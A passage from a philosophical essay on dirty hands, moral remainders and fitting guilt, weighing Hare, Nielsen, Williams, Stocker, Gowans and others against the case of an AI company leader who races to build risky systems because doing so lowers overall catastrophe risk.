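Hare also offers an argument for the premise that Nielsen needs. Some philosophers say that in some situations a person does wrong whatever she does. Hare answers that people use moral thinking to decide how to act, and asks why she should care that both her options are wrong if this doesn't help her choose. That is a good challenge, because wrongness that never affected what anyone did would serve no purpose. But Eggert points out that morality is about more than what to do at a particular moment. If the leader wrongs someone by racing, that may affect what she should do next even if it doesn't affect whether she should race.

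Walzer had already objected to an earlier version of Hare's account, arguing that someone who believes only that guilt is useful is unlikely to feel it. If a guilty politician comes to believe that his guilt is a by-product of sound training, Walzer expects the guilt to fade, and its usefulness with it. Hare's smuggler is a fairly good answer. He knows the whole theory and still feels guilty, because he can't undo his upbringing by deciding that it doesn't apply today, much as a person can know that a glass floor is safe and still be afraid to step on it. Walzer allows for this kind of "superstitious anxiety" but thinks people will feel it less the more fully they accept the theory. Whether this happens is a psychological question, and neither man offers any evidence.

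The American philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a deeper doubt in his London Review of Books review of *Moral Thinking*, the book in which Hare set out the theory. Nagel agrees that it is better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture than to consider it case by case, and that bizarre hypothetical cases don't refute Hare. But he finds it very implausible that our repugnance at betraying someone who trusts us is only the product of a useful upbringing. The reason not to betray a friend seems to come from the friend and her trust. Hare has to call this an illusion, and Nagel thinks he can do so only if impartial concern for everyone is the sole way to justify a moral claim. Hare believed he could derive this from the meaning of words like "ought". Nagel replies that it is a moral intuition like any other, and he seems to be right, since people who reject it don't appear to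 be misusing English. If so, Hare has explained how the commander's guilt could be mistaken but hasn't shown that it is.

### Brandt's reply to Nagel

In *War and Massacre*, written during the Vietnam War, Nagel (1972) defended moral restrictions on how armies fight, arguing against utilitarians that the validity of these restrictions doesn't depend simply on their usefulness. He worried that such restrictions could lead someone into a "moral blind alley", where she must either break one or let a disaster happen, and does wrong either way.

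The utilitarian R. B. Brandt answered him in the same issue of the journal. As Walzer summarises it, Brandt held that a blind alley is impossible, because following guidelines and making calculations will always show either that one course is right or that it doesn't matter which one the person takes.

If each child's life in *Sophie's Choice* counts the same and nothing else separates them, the choice is a tie, and Brandt would presumably give the mother an answer, which is that she may save either. Telling her "it doesn't matter which" need only mean that neither choice would be a mistake, though it sounds heartless.

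Walzer remarks in a footnote that Brandt's rules don't seem to be the kind that anyone could override. They require only careful calculation, so an officer who calculates carefully before killing civilians has obeyed them. The only person likely to break them is the soldier who refuses to kill any more civilians, whatever the cause. Unlike Hare's commander, Brandt's officer hasn't acted against a principle he still holds, so it is hard to see what he could feel guilty about.

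Brandt's reply is a serious answer to people who think that morality sometimes doesn't settle what to do. But like the logical arguments against dilemmas, it doesn't show that Walzer's politician or the leader does nothing wrong, because it is already settled what each of them ought to do.

### Where the three part company

Nielsen, Hare and Brandt all think there is one final verdict and that a person who follows it does no wrong. They disagree about which considerations determine it. Nielsen can give rights a weight of their own. For Hare, rights matter at the intuitive level as principles worth teaching, but at the critical level he counts only how each option affects everyone's interests.

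Nielsen and Hare also disagree about evidence. Nielsen's method appeals to considered judgments, the moral convictions that people keep after thinking them over. Hare thinks it circular to settle a conflict between intuitions by consulting more intuitions, since our upbringing produced them all. Plenty of thoughtful people judge both that the politician was right to order the torture and that he wronged the prisoner. The second judgment is a bigger problem for Nielsen, because Hare can attribute it to upbringing, while Nielsen has to show that people would give it up on reflection. Many still hold it after fifty years of argument about Walzer's example.

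Nielsen expects the politician to feel guilty but thinks he has no reason to, while Hare regards guilt as the mark of a good person. Hare still holds that the commander's act was right, because he judges people separately from acts. He thinks the commander's anguish shows that he is the sort of man who can normally be trusted not to kill. Walzer describes a third attitude, which is pride. If moral rules only summarize past calculations, then someone who worries conscientiously about breaking a rule and then breaks it, when others would only have worried, may properly feel proud.

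Walzer wanted to punish such a politician as well as honour him. Neil Levy, whose chapter Primoratz also introduces, accepts the idea of dirty hands but sides with the consequentialists against punishment. He argues that punishing the politician to deter others would discourage an act that ought to be repeated in the same circumstances, and that the politician does not deserve punishment because he did what he should have done. Levy still calls such acts wrong, and thinks that in a democracy the voters share responsibility for them.

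### The leader's sorrow

Suppose that a 10% risk of catastrophe is the lowest the leader can reach. Nielsen would then say that she ought to race and has nothing to feel guilty about. On his view, she can be sorry that the world faces this risk and that her machines are part of the danger. If the catastrophe happens, her sorrow should be immense, but she still won't have chosen wrongly. Hare would add that she ought to be the kind of person who finds it hard to build something so dangerous, and that we should think less of her if she did it without a qualm.

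Some people who judge by results would not clear her so quickly. Walzer mentions the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who suggested that a politician who does something terrible for a good end has to wait and see whether the end comes about, because he is justified if it does and has committed a crime if it doesn't. This works badly for the leader, because she hopes to lower a risk, and no single outcome can show whether she did. A catastrophe might have happened anyway, and if there is none, there would most likely have been none without her either. A consequentialist does better to judge her by the risks as they stood when she chose.

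She is acquitted only if 10% is the lowest risk she could have reached, not just lower than 12%. If she could have reached 9% by racing a little more slowly, or by sharing her safety research with rivals, then racing as she does is not the lesser evil and she is at fault in the ordinary way. Much criticism of real AI companies is of this kind, including Häggström's comparison with the driver in the fog, and a consequentialist can make it without appealing to dirty hands.

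Hare also warns that people "cook" their moral calculations to suit themselves, and easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie does a lot of good and little harm. This is partly why he thinks we need firm principles. The numbers in the invented case are correct by stipulation, but a real company head should be suspicious if she finds a gap of two percentage points in favour of what she already wanted to do. Hare still allows people to calculate, but he thinks how far they should trust their own calculations depends on how well they know themselves.

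She may also have helped create the choice she faces. Garrett Cullity, another of Primoratz's contributors, argues that a person who faces a bad choice through no fault of her own can justify what she does to the people it harms, so she should feel regret but not remorse. If she brought the choice on herself, she has wronged them, even if she took the best option left. Suppose the leader's early products frightened her rivals into hurrying, which raised the risk from 8% to 12%. Racing now lowers it to 10%, undoing half the increase. A consequentialist can blame her for the earlier decision, if she should have foreseen its effect, and still insist that racing now is faultless. Cullity would say that she ought to race now and that doing so is also wrong.

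### Counting the person who loses

The main objection to this view is that consequentialists can't describe what the sacrificed person has lost. Eggert uses the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone turns it onto another track, where it will kill one. She grants that turning it is permissible because more people are saved, but that reason has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed. He hasn't waived or forfeited that right, so he still has it when the trolley hits him. In Eggert's view, someone who reports only that five lived and one died has left out what is morally bad about infringing that right.

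The consequentialist can reply that the comparison already included the death of the man on the track and gave it the same weight as the death of any of the five. Hare also requires whoever decides to imagine being that man and still be able to accept the decision. Citing his death again afterwards as a further mark against the act seems to count it twice, although Stocker thinks that double-counting is sometimes right. In the leader's case, the 10% already includes the people her own systems would kill. If she had left them out, racing would have looked safer than it is.

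This is a good answer to the charge that consequentialists overlook the victim. Nielsen can go further, because Eggert objects to theories that reduce morality to good results, and Nielsen's theory needn't do that. He can weigh the man's right along with the man's death, and say that both were outweighed. Thomas Hurka has argued that even a theory with a single value may leave room for sorrow over what was given up.

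But the reply only concerns how bad the loss is. If a falling rock had killed the man on the side track, his death would have been just as great a loss, but his family would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. They can ask the person who turned the trolley. Nielsen might allow for this by treating a death at someone's hands as a worse evil than a death by accident. That would make turning the trolley somewhat harder to justify, but the family aren't disputing the justification. They want the person who turned the trolley to face them. A consequentialist can agree that she should if it would do some good, but otherwise he has to say that she owes them nothing.

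## Williams on regret and the claim that was not met

For both Nielsen and Hare, whether anyone did wrong depends on the final verdict. Bernard Williams thought this missed something people know from making hard choices. Hare had been his tutor at Oxford, and Williams later succeeded him as professor there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams was always drawn to the ancient Greeks' way of doing philosophy and put off by Hare's.

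Williams's argument about regret comes from the same 1965 paper in which he gave up agglomeration. In its opening, which Cambridge University Press put online as *Ethical consistency* (2009), he complains that philosophers have treated emotions as mere accompaniments of moral judgment. He thinks what a man feels in various circumstances has a good deal to do with whether he is admirable. Hare could agree, since he would have thought less of the naval commander if the commander had felt no anguish. But Hare attributed the anguish to a good upbringing, while Williams thought it could be a correct response to a duty the person had not carried out.

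### Why a losing "ought" is not like a false belief

Suppose the leader believes that a rival will release a new model in March, and also that the rival won't have enough chips until June. When she notices that these beliefs conflict, she has a reason to doubt both. If she then learns that the chips have arrived, she drops the second belief, and nothing of it remains for her to regret.

Desires work differently. If she wants to go to a concert and also to spend that evening with her daughter, discovering the clash doesn't weaken either desire. She may go to the concert, think she chose well, and still be sorry she missed the evening at home, and her sorrow isn't a mistake she needs to correct.

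Williams thought that conflicts of obligation are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. When Agamemnon decides to sacrifice his daughter, he hasn't discovered that he was wrong to think he ought not to kill her. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, quotes Williams's complaint that theories which deny moral conflict "eliminate from the scene the 'ought' that is not acted upon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* adds that, in another paper, Williams denied that the same is true of beliefs. A rational person has to regard conflicts between beliefs as ultimately removable.

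Williams also saw that obligations differ somewhat from desires. Someone with too many desires can try to want less, but she can't escape her duties by caring less about them. A moral claim, in words that de Wijze quotes, is "something that I may not ignore".

Williams needs this difference, because the mere fact that a feeling persists proves very little. A man who gave up smoking ten years ago may still want a cigarette, and this doesn't show that he ought to have one. Williams argues that someone in a moral conflict takes both duties to be real claims on him. If he dismisses one as soon as the other outweighs it, he can't also hold that he was right to see two claims. An opponent could reply that one claim was only apparent, and that he realized this by thinking it over. That happens when a person misjudges the facts, but Agamemnon learns nothing about his daughter that makes it any less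 bad to kill her.

In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon asks how he could become a deserter. He decides to make the sacrifice, says "May it be well", and puts on what Williams translates as "the harness of necessity". A violent frenzy then comes over him, and he could dare anything. Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, reads the chorus as accepting his choice but criticising his lack of feeling about it. Agamemnon embraces the killing as simply the right thing to do.

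Years later Agamemnon's wife, Clytemnestra, murders him in revenge. She asks the chorus why they never banished him for sacrificing their daughter. Even someone who thinks the fleet had to sail can understand why she didn't regard the matter as closed.

### The driver and the politician

Williams returned to regret in "Moral Luck" (1976), with the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nick compares this case with two variations. In one, a driver sees another car hit the child and feels regret. In the other, she falls asleep at the wheel, hits the child herself and feels remorse. Williams called the lorry driver's feeling *agent-regret*, sorrow at having been the cause.

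Other people will try to talk the careful driver out of this feeling, and Williams thinks they are right to try. But he points out that the driver wouldn't need consoling if he stood in the same relation to the death as everyone else. Williams writes that in the story of a person's life "there is an authority exercised by what one has done", even if it was unintentional.

Agent-regret involves wishing that things had been otherwise, but not necessarily wishing, all things considered, that one had acted otherwise. It therefore seems to suit the leader, who wishes her rivals had been more careful but would still race. Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that people can feel agent-regret even when they don't regret the result of what they did. If so, a leader who is glad that the total danger fell could still be sorry about her own part in that danger.

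But the leader is not much like the lorry driver. He had no idea that the child would run out, whereas she knows that her systems may kill people and builds them anyway. He has also caused a death, while she may never cause one. If no catastrophe happens, or a rival's system causes one, the risk she created will have come to nothing. Agent-regret fits her best if her own systems cause a catastrophe, and even then it leaves out her choice to run the risk. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Nick discusses, similarly worries that a person who feels only agent-regret in such cases doesn't really see himself as an agent.

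In "Politics and Moral Character" (1978), Williams discussed people who knowingly do morally disagreeable things. He thought politicians who never do such things are unlikely to achieve even the moral aims of politics, so they must sometimes lie, bully or break a promise. He wanted them to be reluctant, because only people who hate doing such things when they are necessary are likely to avoid them when they aren't. A consequentialist can accept both the need for these acts and this reason for reluctance.

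Williams also held that the people affected by a politician's act may justly complain that the politician wronged them, even if the act was right. He thought this especially likely when the act is justified by its good consequences but overrides somebody's right, since rights exist partly so that better consequences can't simply override them. The leader defends racing in this way, by citing a drop of two percentage points, and the people near her machines may reply that they never agreed to be part of the calculation. Nielsen would say that their complaint fails if the calculation favours her. Williams needs a reason to think it still holds, and many of his followers have looked for one in the feelings of the person who acted.

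### From feeling guilty to having done wrong

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces and fight, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. Whichever he chose, he would probably have felt guilty about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral dilemmas, which McConnell wrote, breaks the argument from such cases into four claims:

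1. When the agent acts, she feels remorse or guilt.
2. This feeling is appropriate.
3. If she had acted on the other requirement instead, she would have felt remorse or guilt about that.
4. That feeling would have been equally appropriate.

To connect feelings with facts, the argument also needs the premise that remorse and guilt are appropriate only if the person has done something wrong. It then follows that she does wrong whatever she chooses, so she faces a genuine dilemma.

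The leader isn't in a genuine dilemma, but a simpler argument would be enough to show that she did wrong. If she feels guilty about racing, her guilt is appropriate, and guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, then racing is wrong. This argument depends on whether her guilt is appropriate, not on how she would have felt about staying out.

McConnell (1978) and the philosopher Earl Conee (1982) objected that the argument begs the question. They granted that the student should feel bad, but there are several ways of feeling bad. Edmund Santurri gives the example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg under battlefield conditions without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, yet she can rightly believe that she has done nothing wrong. People can also regret things they had no part in, such as a fire at a neighbour's house, and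 we might think less of them if they didn't.

We also can't tell regret from remorse by how much it hurts, since either can be mild or terrible. But remorse includes the belief that one did wrong, so anyone who says the student should feel *remorse* assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. If we say only that he should feel something painful, an opponent can agree and call it regret.

This is a good objection, and Williams had noticed the gap himself. In a passage that Matchett quotes, he distinguishes a man who regrets having had to do something distressing or appalling from a man who regrets having done what he ought not to have done. The medic is like the first man. The fact that the leader feels terrible isn't enough to show that she is more like the second.

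The entry also challenges the premise that guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing. In its example, a seven-year-old boy, Johnny, sleds under a car at a junction and dies. The driver, Bill, had the right of way, was within the speed limit and couldn't have seen him coming. Bill still feels something best described as remorse or guilt.

Bill's guilt is in one way unwarranted. But McConnell asks us to imagine that Bill had said instead that the death was terrible, that it wasn't his fault, and that he owed the parents no apology. He would be right about fault, though it is hard to imagine a person being so detached. People can't turn guilt on and off to match their exact degree of responsibility. McConnell adds a psychological explanation, on which moral emotions are automatic responses that probably evolved because they help people live together. If so, we should expect them whenever somebody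 does what is normally forbidden, even when it is justified.

An opponent of dirty hands has to be careful with this second challenge. If Bill's guilt is appropriate even though he did no wrong, the consistency objection loses its premise that only wrongdoing leaves guilt or a debt, and the leader too could rightly feel guilty without having acted wrongly. Nielsen would do better to say that Bill's guilt is understandable, and perhaps to his credit, but mistaken.

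### When guilt fits

Nick uses a distinction from the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson to separate several meanings of "appropriate." An emotion is *fitting* if it matches its object, as fear matches something dangerous. Whether it is morally right to feel the emotion and whether it is useful are separate questions. If someone loses a promotion to a colleague, her anger may be fitting, but she may also have a good reason not to be angry because she will soon need the colleague's support.

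This clears up the sled case. Bill's guilt may be a sign of decency without being fitting, because he was not at fault. Hare would say the same of the commander's anguish. It also means we can't show that the leader's guilt is fitting by pointing out that we would dislike her if she didn't feel it.

Nick's own argument that a kind of guilt can be fitting after a justified act relies on the idea that an emotion may match part of a situation. If a friend wins the promotion I wanted, I can be happy for her and sad for myself. Neither feeling is irrational, and I might lose sight of something important if I forced myself to have only one. Similarly, the leader could be relieved that the total danger has fallen and also feel guilty about the people her machines endanger. Her guilt needn't be another judgment about whether she should have raced.

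Nick considers a case in which a criminal holds three hostages and tells one of them to kill another. If she does, she and the third hostage go free, and if she refuses, all three die. She does it, goes home and is hardly troubled, because it was the lesser evil. Something seems to be missing from her response. Regret would leave out the fact that she did the killing. Agent-regret would put her in the same position as the lorry driver, who only happened to be in the wrong place. Ordinary remorse would imply that she had no justification.

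De Wijze thinks tragic remorse fills this gap. As Nick explains it, someone who feels this remorse has acted voluntarily and for good moral reasons, but has violated a serious moral value in doing so. She would do the same again, and she doesn't think she has to change the part of her character that led her to act. But she thinks she should repair the harm and justify herself, perhaps in public, to those who suffered it.

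Nick thinks this feeling also has practical uses. People who expect to feel it will look harder for another way out, and may find that they dismissed some options too quickly. That would be valuable in the leader, whose whole defence fails if she could have reached 9%. The feeling also helps explain why a person might apologise for something she would do again.

These are good reasons to want company heads who are capable of tragic remorse, but they concern whether the feeling is useful, not whether it is fitting. For it to be fitting, the leader must have violated something in a way that her justification doesn't excuse. Critics deny that she has, and renaming the emotion doesn't show that they are wrong. McConnell could say that the killer in the hostage case should feel a horrified kind of regret at having had to kill, which is neither agent-regret nor remorse. Tragic remorse differs from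 that regret mainly in including the killer's thought that she wronged her victim, and describing how she feels isn't enough to show that the thought is true.

De Wijze answers that moral emotions are evidence, and can break the tie that he thinks theory leaves. This is reasonable up to a point, since people often notice that something is wrong before they can say why. But feelings can outlast their reasons, as in Nick's example of people who know that flying is safe and are still afraid of it. Bill's guilt also counts against de Wijze. It shows that people who cause terrible harm feel guilty even when hardly anybody thinks they did wrong, and if they would feel guilty either way, their guilt is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

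Another difficulty with tragic remorse is that much of it concerns the agent's own stain. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams treated shame as the emotion that helps a person understand what she has become and rebuild herself. Guilt, he thought, can direct her towards the people she has wronged, who may demand reparation. Someone living with the risk from the leader's machines presumably cares little whether the leader feels stained. If the leader's tragic remorse is to match anything outside her, it has to match that person's complaint.

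### Defeated but not cancelled

Fives tries to explain why such a complaint remains valid. He agrees with Williams that nobody may discard a binding moral reason simply because a weightier one conflicts with it. But he argues that Williams never explains when or how an outweighed reason is still binding, and that without this explanation it is unclear why anyone should regret having acted against it.

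To fill the gap, Fives distinguishes a *defeated* reason, which loses to a stronger one but may still bind, from a *cancelled* reason, which no longer binds at all. If a murderer comes to the door and a lie is the only way to save his victim, the duty to tell the truth is both defeated and cancelled, so there is nothing to regret about lying. But sometimes a person ought to lie to somebody who deserves the truth, and she should then feel guilty because the defeated duty still binds her. Similarly, if she misses a meeting with a friend to help an accident victim, she is still bound by her promise to meet, because the friend never released her from it.

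Fives argues that a defeated reason can still be binding unless there is some rationale for thinking that defeat cancels it. People who deny that moral conflicts exist assume that defeat always does, usually on the grounds that conflicting reasons would otherwise demand the impossible. This argument relies on agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Fives rejects that principle, as Williams did.

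This is more helpful than asking how bad the agent feels, but it is not quite complete. Fives shows that a defeated reason *may* survive, but he gives only examples of when it does. The examples suggest, though he doesn't say so, that the duty survives if the person it was owed to still has a claim to it. The murderer has no claim to be told where his victim is, while the friend has done nothing to lose her claim. By that rule, the leader's duty not to endanger people would survive, because they have neither released her from it nor forfeited their protection.

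The word "binding" is also ambiguous. If it means that the leader is still under a final requirement not to race, Fives has put her back into a dilemma, and the inheritance argument applies to her again. He avoids this if he means only that the people to whom she owed the duty can still hold its breach against her. Her guilt then matches their claim. But a consequentialist will ask why that claim should still stand after a decision that took it fully into account, and the examples alone won't persuade him.

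Fives's second objection is that Williams gives no good reason why "thick" ethical concepts must always prevail in moral conflicts. These concepts, such as cowardice and brutality, both describe an act and judge it, and Williams thought that they should settle what to do, rather than the bare idea of obligation. For Agamemnon the deciding concept was desertion. If a thick concept must always prevail, the bare obligation not to harm others could never have decided the matter, and there is little to regret in failing to meet it. Similarly, the head of an AI company who thinks of herself as the responsible one, who can't desert the field to worse people, may have decided to race before considering the people she would endanger.

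### What the leader's guilt would match

Suppose one of the leader's own systems causes the catastrophe. She tells the survivors that she is deeply sorry, that the numbers favoured racing, and that she has nothing to feel guilty about. Most people would recoil from her, as they would from Bill if he were so calm. Williams and de Wijze can explain this by saying that she wronged the survivors and doesn't see it. McConnell and Hare can say that decent people can't be so detached, and that her detachment is alarming in someone who builds dangerous machines. Both explanations predict the same reaction, so we can't use the reaction to decide which is correct.

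Still, the two cases differ once Bill and the leader think carefully about what happened. Bill's guilt rests on a suspicion that he could have done something differently, and the facts show that he couldn't. If the leader reviews the facts, she finds that she knowingly exposed these people to danger from her own systems, that she could have refrained, and that nobody asked them. Her guilt doesn't depend on a factual mistake that a friend could correct. Hare would have to say that it rests on a moral mistake, and that she remembers accurately what she did to these people but didn't wrong them.

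So her guilt is understandable on either view, but it is fitting only if the survivors have a sound complaint against her. If they do, guilt would be fitting even if she felt none. Williams hoped to infer the unmet claim from the regret, but we can't know that the regret is fitting without first establishing the claim.

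## Stocker and Gowans on wrongs that survive the right choice

Michael Stocker and Christopher Gowans try to supply the reason Williams left out for thinking that the survivors' complaint is sound. They agree with Nielsen that deliberation can end in a single verdict, and in the leader's case the verdict is to race. But they think the moral assessment of an act includes more than the verdict. Similarly, a flat can be damp even if it is the best one a family can afford and they are right to take it.

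Nielsen can accept this about both flats and acts, since he never denied that lesser evils are evils. Stocker and Gowans have to show that what remains is sometimes a *wrong*, not just something bad. Stocker's argument is about how people evaluate acts, and Gowans's is about what people owe each other.

### Stocker on counting a bad feature twice

Stocker defended the idea of dirty hands in *Dirty Hands and Ordinary Life* (1989), a chapter of his book *Plural and Conflicting Values*. He finds nothing conceptually odd in an act that is both justified and wrong, because he thinks much the same thing happens in ordinary choices.

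Stocker distinguishes evaluations that guide action from evaluations that don't. When Walzer's politician decides whether to order the torture, the prisoner's agony counts against it and the lives in the apartment buildings count for it. The lives matter more, so he should give the order. Afterwards, somebody may call the act cruel without thinking that the politician should have refused. This judgment evaluates the act without giving advice, as when a historian calls a sixteenth-century execution cruel.

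So the agony counts twice, once in the weighing, where it is outweighed, and again as a bad thing in its own right, which the politician can fittingly feel bad about. According to *Dirty Hands and Ordinary Life*, ordinary conflicts also work this way when a choice is entirely justified and still regrettable, but in a case of dirty hands the morally required act is also immoral.

To make sense of that stronger claim, Stocker allows for an "ought" that nobody can fulfil. The politician ought to save the people in the buildings and ought not to torture the prisoner, and he can't do both. This pair is useless to him as advice, which would be a good reason to drop one of them if every "ought" were advice. But an "ought" can also state a standard that an act meets or fails to meet. A bankrupt with no money still ought to pay his creditors, and they may reasonably say so, although advising him to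 pay would be pointless. Similarly, the politician could have met either standard but not both, and he failed to meet one.

This gives Stocker an answer to Hare, who asked why someone deciding what to do should care that both her options are wrong. Perhaps she shouldn't care while deciding, but it may still matter afterwards, when she has to face the people she harmed.

The obvious objection is that counting the same thing twice is a mistake, and sometimes it is. Suppose racing leads to ten disasters in every hundred worlds, four of them caused by the leader's own systems, while staying out leads to twelve. If she only wants to choose the option with the fewest disasters, she should count those four once. Adding them again because they are her doing would raise the total for racing to fourteen and make staying out look better.

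Stocker's second count, however, isn't added to the same sum as the first. A student can pass an exam despite getting question three wrong. Her grade already reflects the lost marks, but her answer is still wrong, and nobody would accuse the examiner of double counting for saying so. In the same way, someone can say that the leader's machines endangered people without asking her to recalculate whether the race was justified.

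The comparison with an exam also shows a gap in Stocker's account. An exam answer is right or wrong before anyone adds up the marks, but Nielsen thinks an act is right or wrong only in total, with cruelty and danger counting against it. Pointing out that the cruelty is still there after the weighing doesn't refute him. An "ought" that nobody can fulfil might refute him, but the bankrupt isn't quite the example Stocker needs, because he simply can't pay his debt and nothing outweighs it.

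Another doubt about the second count is that there may not always be anything left to count. A woman who pays five pounds for a book that is worth ten to her has no reason to regret spending the money, because the book makes up for it. Stocker and Thomas Hurka disagreed about cases where one person gains and another loses.

### Regret with only one value

*Value monism* is the view that there is only one basic kind of good, such as pleasure, while pluralists think there are several. Stocker argued in his book that only pluralists can explain how someone can rationally regret not doing something else she could have done, while still thinking she chose correctly.

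Johnson (1996), who took part in an online discussion of the dispute at Brown University, explains the puzzle with holidays. If you took the most pleasant holiday available, it is hard to see how you could rationally regret not taking a slightly less pleasant one. If there are two kinds of good, the regret could be rational, because the other holiday might have been worse overall but better in one way. But if pleasure is all that matters, the best holiday seems to contain everything of value in the other one and more.

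Hurka (1996) argues that you can reasonably regret giving up a good when you chose rightly, provided it was a different instance of the good from the one you chose. It needn't be a different kind of good. Suppose you can give a friend one pleasure, or that pleasure and another as well. If you give him both, you have nothing to regret, because he still gets the first one. But suppose you can give five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Ben, and you rightly choose Ben. Ben's ten units don't include Ann's five, so you can be sorry that Ann goes without, even if you think pleasure is the only good. Hurka thinks the same applies to pleasures at different times, and to pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy.

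He derives this from a more general view. As Hooker (1996) summarises it, people should care about good things in proportion to how good they are. You should therefore be more pleased about Ben than sorry about Ann, but still somewhat sorry about Ann.

Stocker (1996) replied with the case of a parent who has to spend most of his free time with a sick child and regrets neglecting the child's brother. Stocker thinks it matters in itself who gains or loses, and that a theory which allows for this already recognises more than one value. He doesn't think a difference in place is enough to justify regret, since he would have no reason to regret seeing the film *Fargo* at the cinema on 68th Street when he could have had exactly the same pleasure on 83rd Street. If Ann's lost pleasure is different, it must be because Ann herself matters.

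Hurka says this begs the question. He calls a theory monistic if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good. A hedonist who is sorry for Ann still thinks her pleasure would have been good simply because it was pleasure. If any theory that allows regret is pluralist by definition, the claim that regret requires pluralism is uninformative.

Others doubted that a monist could explain why the regret is rational. Johnson asked why it should matter to a hedonist that Ann in particular went without, if only the total determines what is best. McIntyre (1996) objected that the hedonist can find something better in Ann's option only by ignoring Ben, which is a kind of error. Hurka's good answer was that a pluralist who regrets giving up some knowledge for a greater pleasure is also looking at only one side of the choice, so if that is an error, pluralists make it too.

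Hurka seems right about regret. A parent can be sorry one son had a dull summer without supposing the two boys' happiness differs in kind. But Stocker is right that the parent is sorry *for the boy*, and that his brother's happiness doesn't compensate him. Hurka can accept this too, since he says the forgone outcome would have been better for the person who lost it.

This partly supports Stocker's case for dirty hands, since even a strict hedonist has something left to count a second time when one person gains and another loses. But it also supports Nielsen, because it shows that regret can be rational when nobody has done wrong. The parent who nursed the sick boy hasn't wronged the boy's brother. Such regret is milder than guilt. If the leader divided her feelings as Hurka recommends, she would mostly be satisfied that she had lowered the danger and feel a smaller sorrow for the people her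 machines endanger, which is much less than Walzer wanted from his politician.

### Gowans on verdicts and remainders

In *Innocence Lost*, Gowans (1994) argues that wrongdoing can be inescapable, but he rejects the dilemmas thesis, which says that final verdicts about what to do can conflict. In *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, Lane (2025) sets out his reasoning in detail before criticising it. When two duties clash, Gowans thinks correct deliberation leads to one of three verdicts: the agent ought to do the first thing, she ought to do the second, or she ought to do one of them and may choose which. In *Sophie's Choice*, the mother ought to save one of her children, but it isn't true of either child that she ought to save that one.

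His argument starts from the practical purpose of deliberation. Someone who sincerely concludes that she ought to do a thing intends to do it, even if weakness of will then stops her. It is irrational to intend something you know you can't do, or to intend each of two things without intending to do both. So if the leader concluded that she ought to race and that she ought to stay out, she would have to intend to do both, which she knows is impossible.

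This argument resembles the agglomeration argument against dilemmas, but it is harder to resist because it combines intentions instead of duties. People often have two duties that they can't carry out together, but someone who plans to be in both London and Paris at noon has made a bad plan. The weaker step is the link between "ought" and intention, because many people believe they ought to visit a lonely relative and never intend to. Gowans restricts the link to people who take morality seriously as a guide to action.

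Gowans still disagrees with Nielsen. He defends the remainders thesis, which says that wrongdoing can be unavoidable even when the final verdict is clear. In some conflicts, he writes, whatever a person does will be "morally wrong in the sense of transgressing some moral value". He therefore uses "wrong" in two senses. In the first, an act is wrong if correct deliberation rules it out, so no act can be both right and wrong. In the second, an act is wrong if it violates a responsibility to somebody, which the right choice may do. As Oberdiek (1994) put it in a review of the book, a person who does the morally best thing often still does wrong.

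Anyone can escape a contradiction by giving a word a second meaning, so Gowans has to show that the second meaning corresponds to something. He thought Williams and others had described the distress people feel after hard choices without explaining why it makes sense. He adapts a method from John Rawls, treating both general principles and reactions to particular cases as credible but fallible, and looking for the account that makes the most sense of them together. Under this method, the principle that a right act can't be wrong doesn't automatically take priority over the judgment that Sophie's anguish is more than a mistake.

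### Responsibilities to particular people

Gowans's explanation begins with the fact that people are irreplaceable. When a television breaks, a new one of the same model does everything the old one did. But in Sophocles's *Antigone*, Creon absurdly suggests that his son can easily find another woman to replace the fiancée Creon has condemned. Gowans takes this to show that each person has a unique value. We also have responsibilities to people that depend on who they are and how we are related to them, and we mostly learn what these responsibilities are by knowing the people. A woman who saves her husband instead of a stranger needn't think that he is worth more, because she has a responsibility to him that she doesn't have to the stranger.

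Because these responsibilities come from separate people, they can conflict, as when two friends need help on the same evening. If our only responsibility were to produce as much good as possible, we could meet it by helping the friend in greater need. On Gowans's view, perhaps we should still help that friend, but the other friend also has a claim to our help, and we fail to meet it.

Gowans says responsibilities are *comparable* but not *convertible*. If you choose an investment that pays $100,000 over one that pays $50,000, you get everything the smaller one offered and more. If you choose a Kandinsky over a Degas for the space above the couch, you may choose correctly, but you don't get what the Degas would have given you. He thinks responsibilities are like the paintings, including responsibilities to two friends who both need help. Ann and Ben illustrate this better than the paintings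 do, because their case shows that a lesser good can be lost even when both goods are of the same kind.

*Innocence Lost* also discusses Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, which takes place on a British warship in 1797, soon after two large naval mutinies. An officer named Claggart falsely accuses Billy, a popular young sailor, of plotting another. Captain Vere tells Billy to answer the charge, but his stammer keeps him from speaking, and he hits Claggart and kills him. Vere knows that Billy is no mutineer and didn't mean to kill. But striking a superior officer is a capital crime in wartime, and Vere fears that the crew would see mercy as weakness. He persuades a hastily assembled court to have Billy hanged.

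If Vere is right about the danger of mutiny and has no safer option, Gowans's account would imply that he should have Billy hanged and that he wrongs Billy by doing so, because protecting the fleet doesn't discharge what he owes this particular man. Just before he dies, Billy blesses Vere. This sounds like forgiveness, which would be out of place if Vere had done him no wrong. The story gives less evidence that Vere feels guilty, since he dies murmuring Billy's name but the narrator says it wasn't in remorse. However, if the wrong lies in what Vere owed Billy, it doesn't depend on whether Vere feels remorse.

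The ship's surgeon privately thinks that Vere should lock Billy up and leave the case to the admiral. If locking Billy up would have been safe, hanging him was not the lesser evil, and Vere is like a leader who could have reached 9%.

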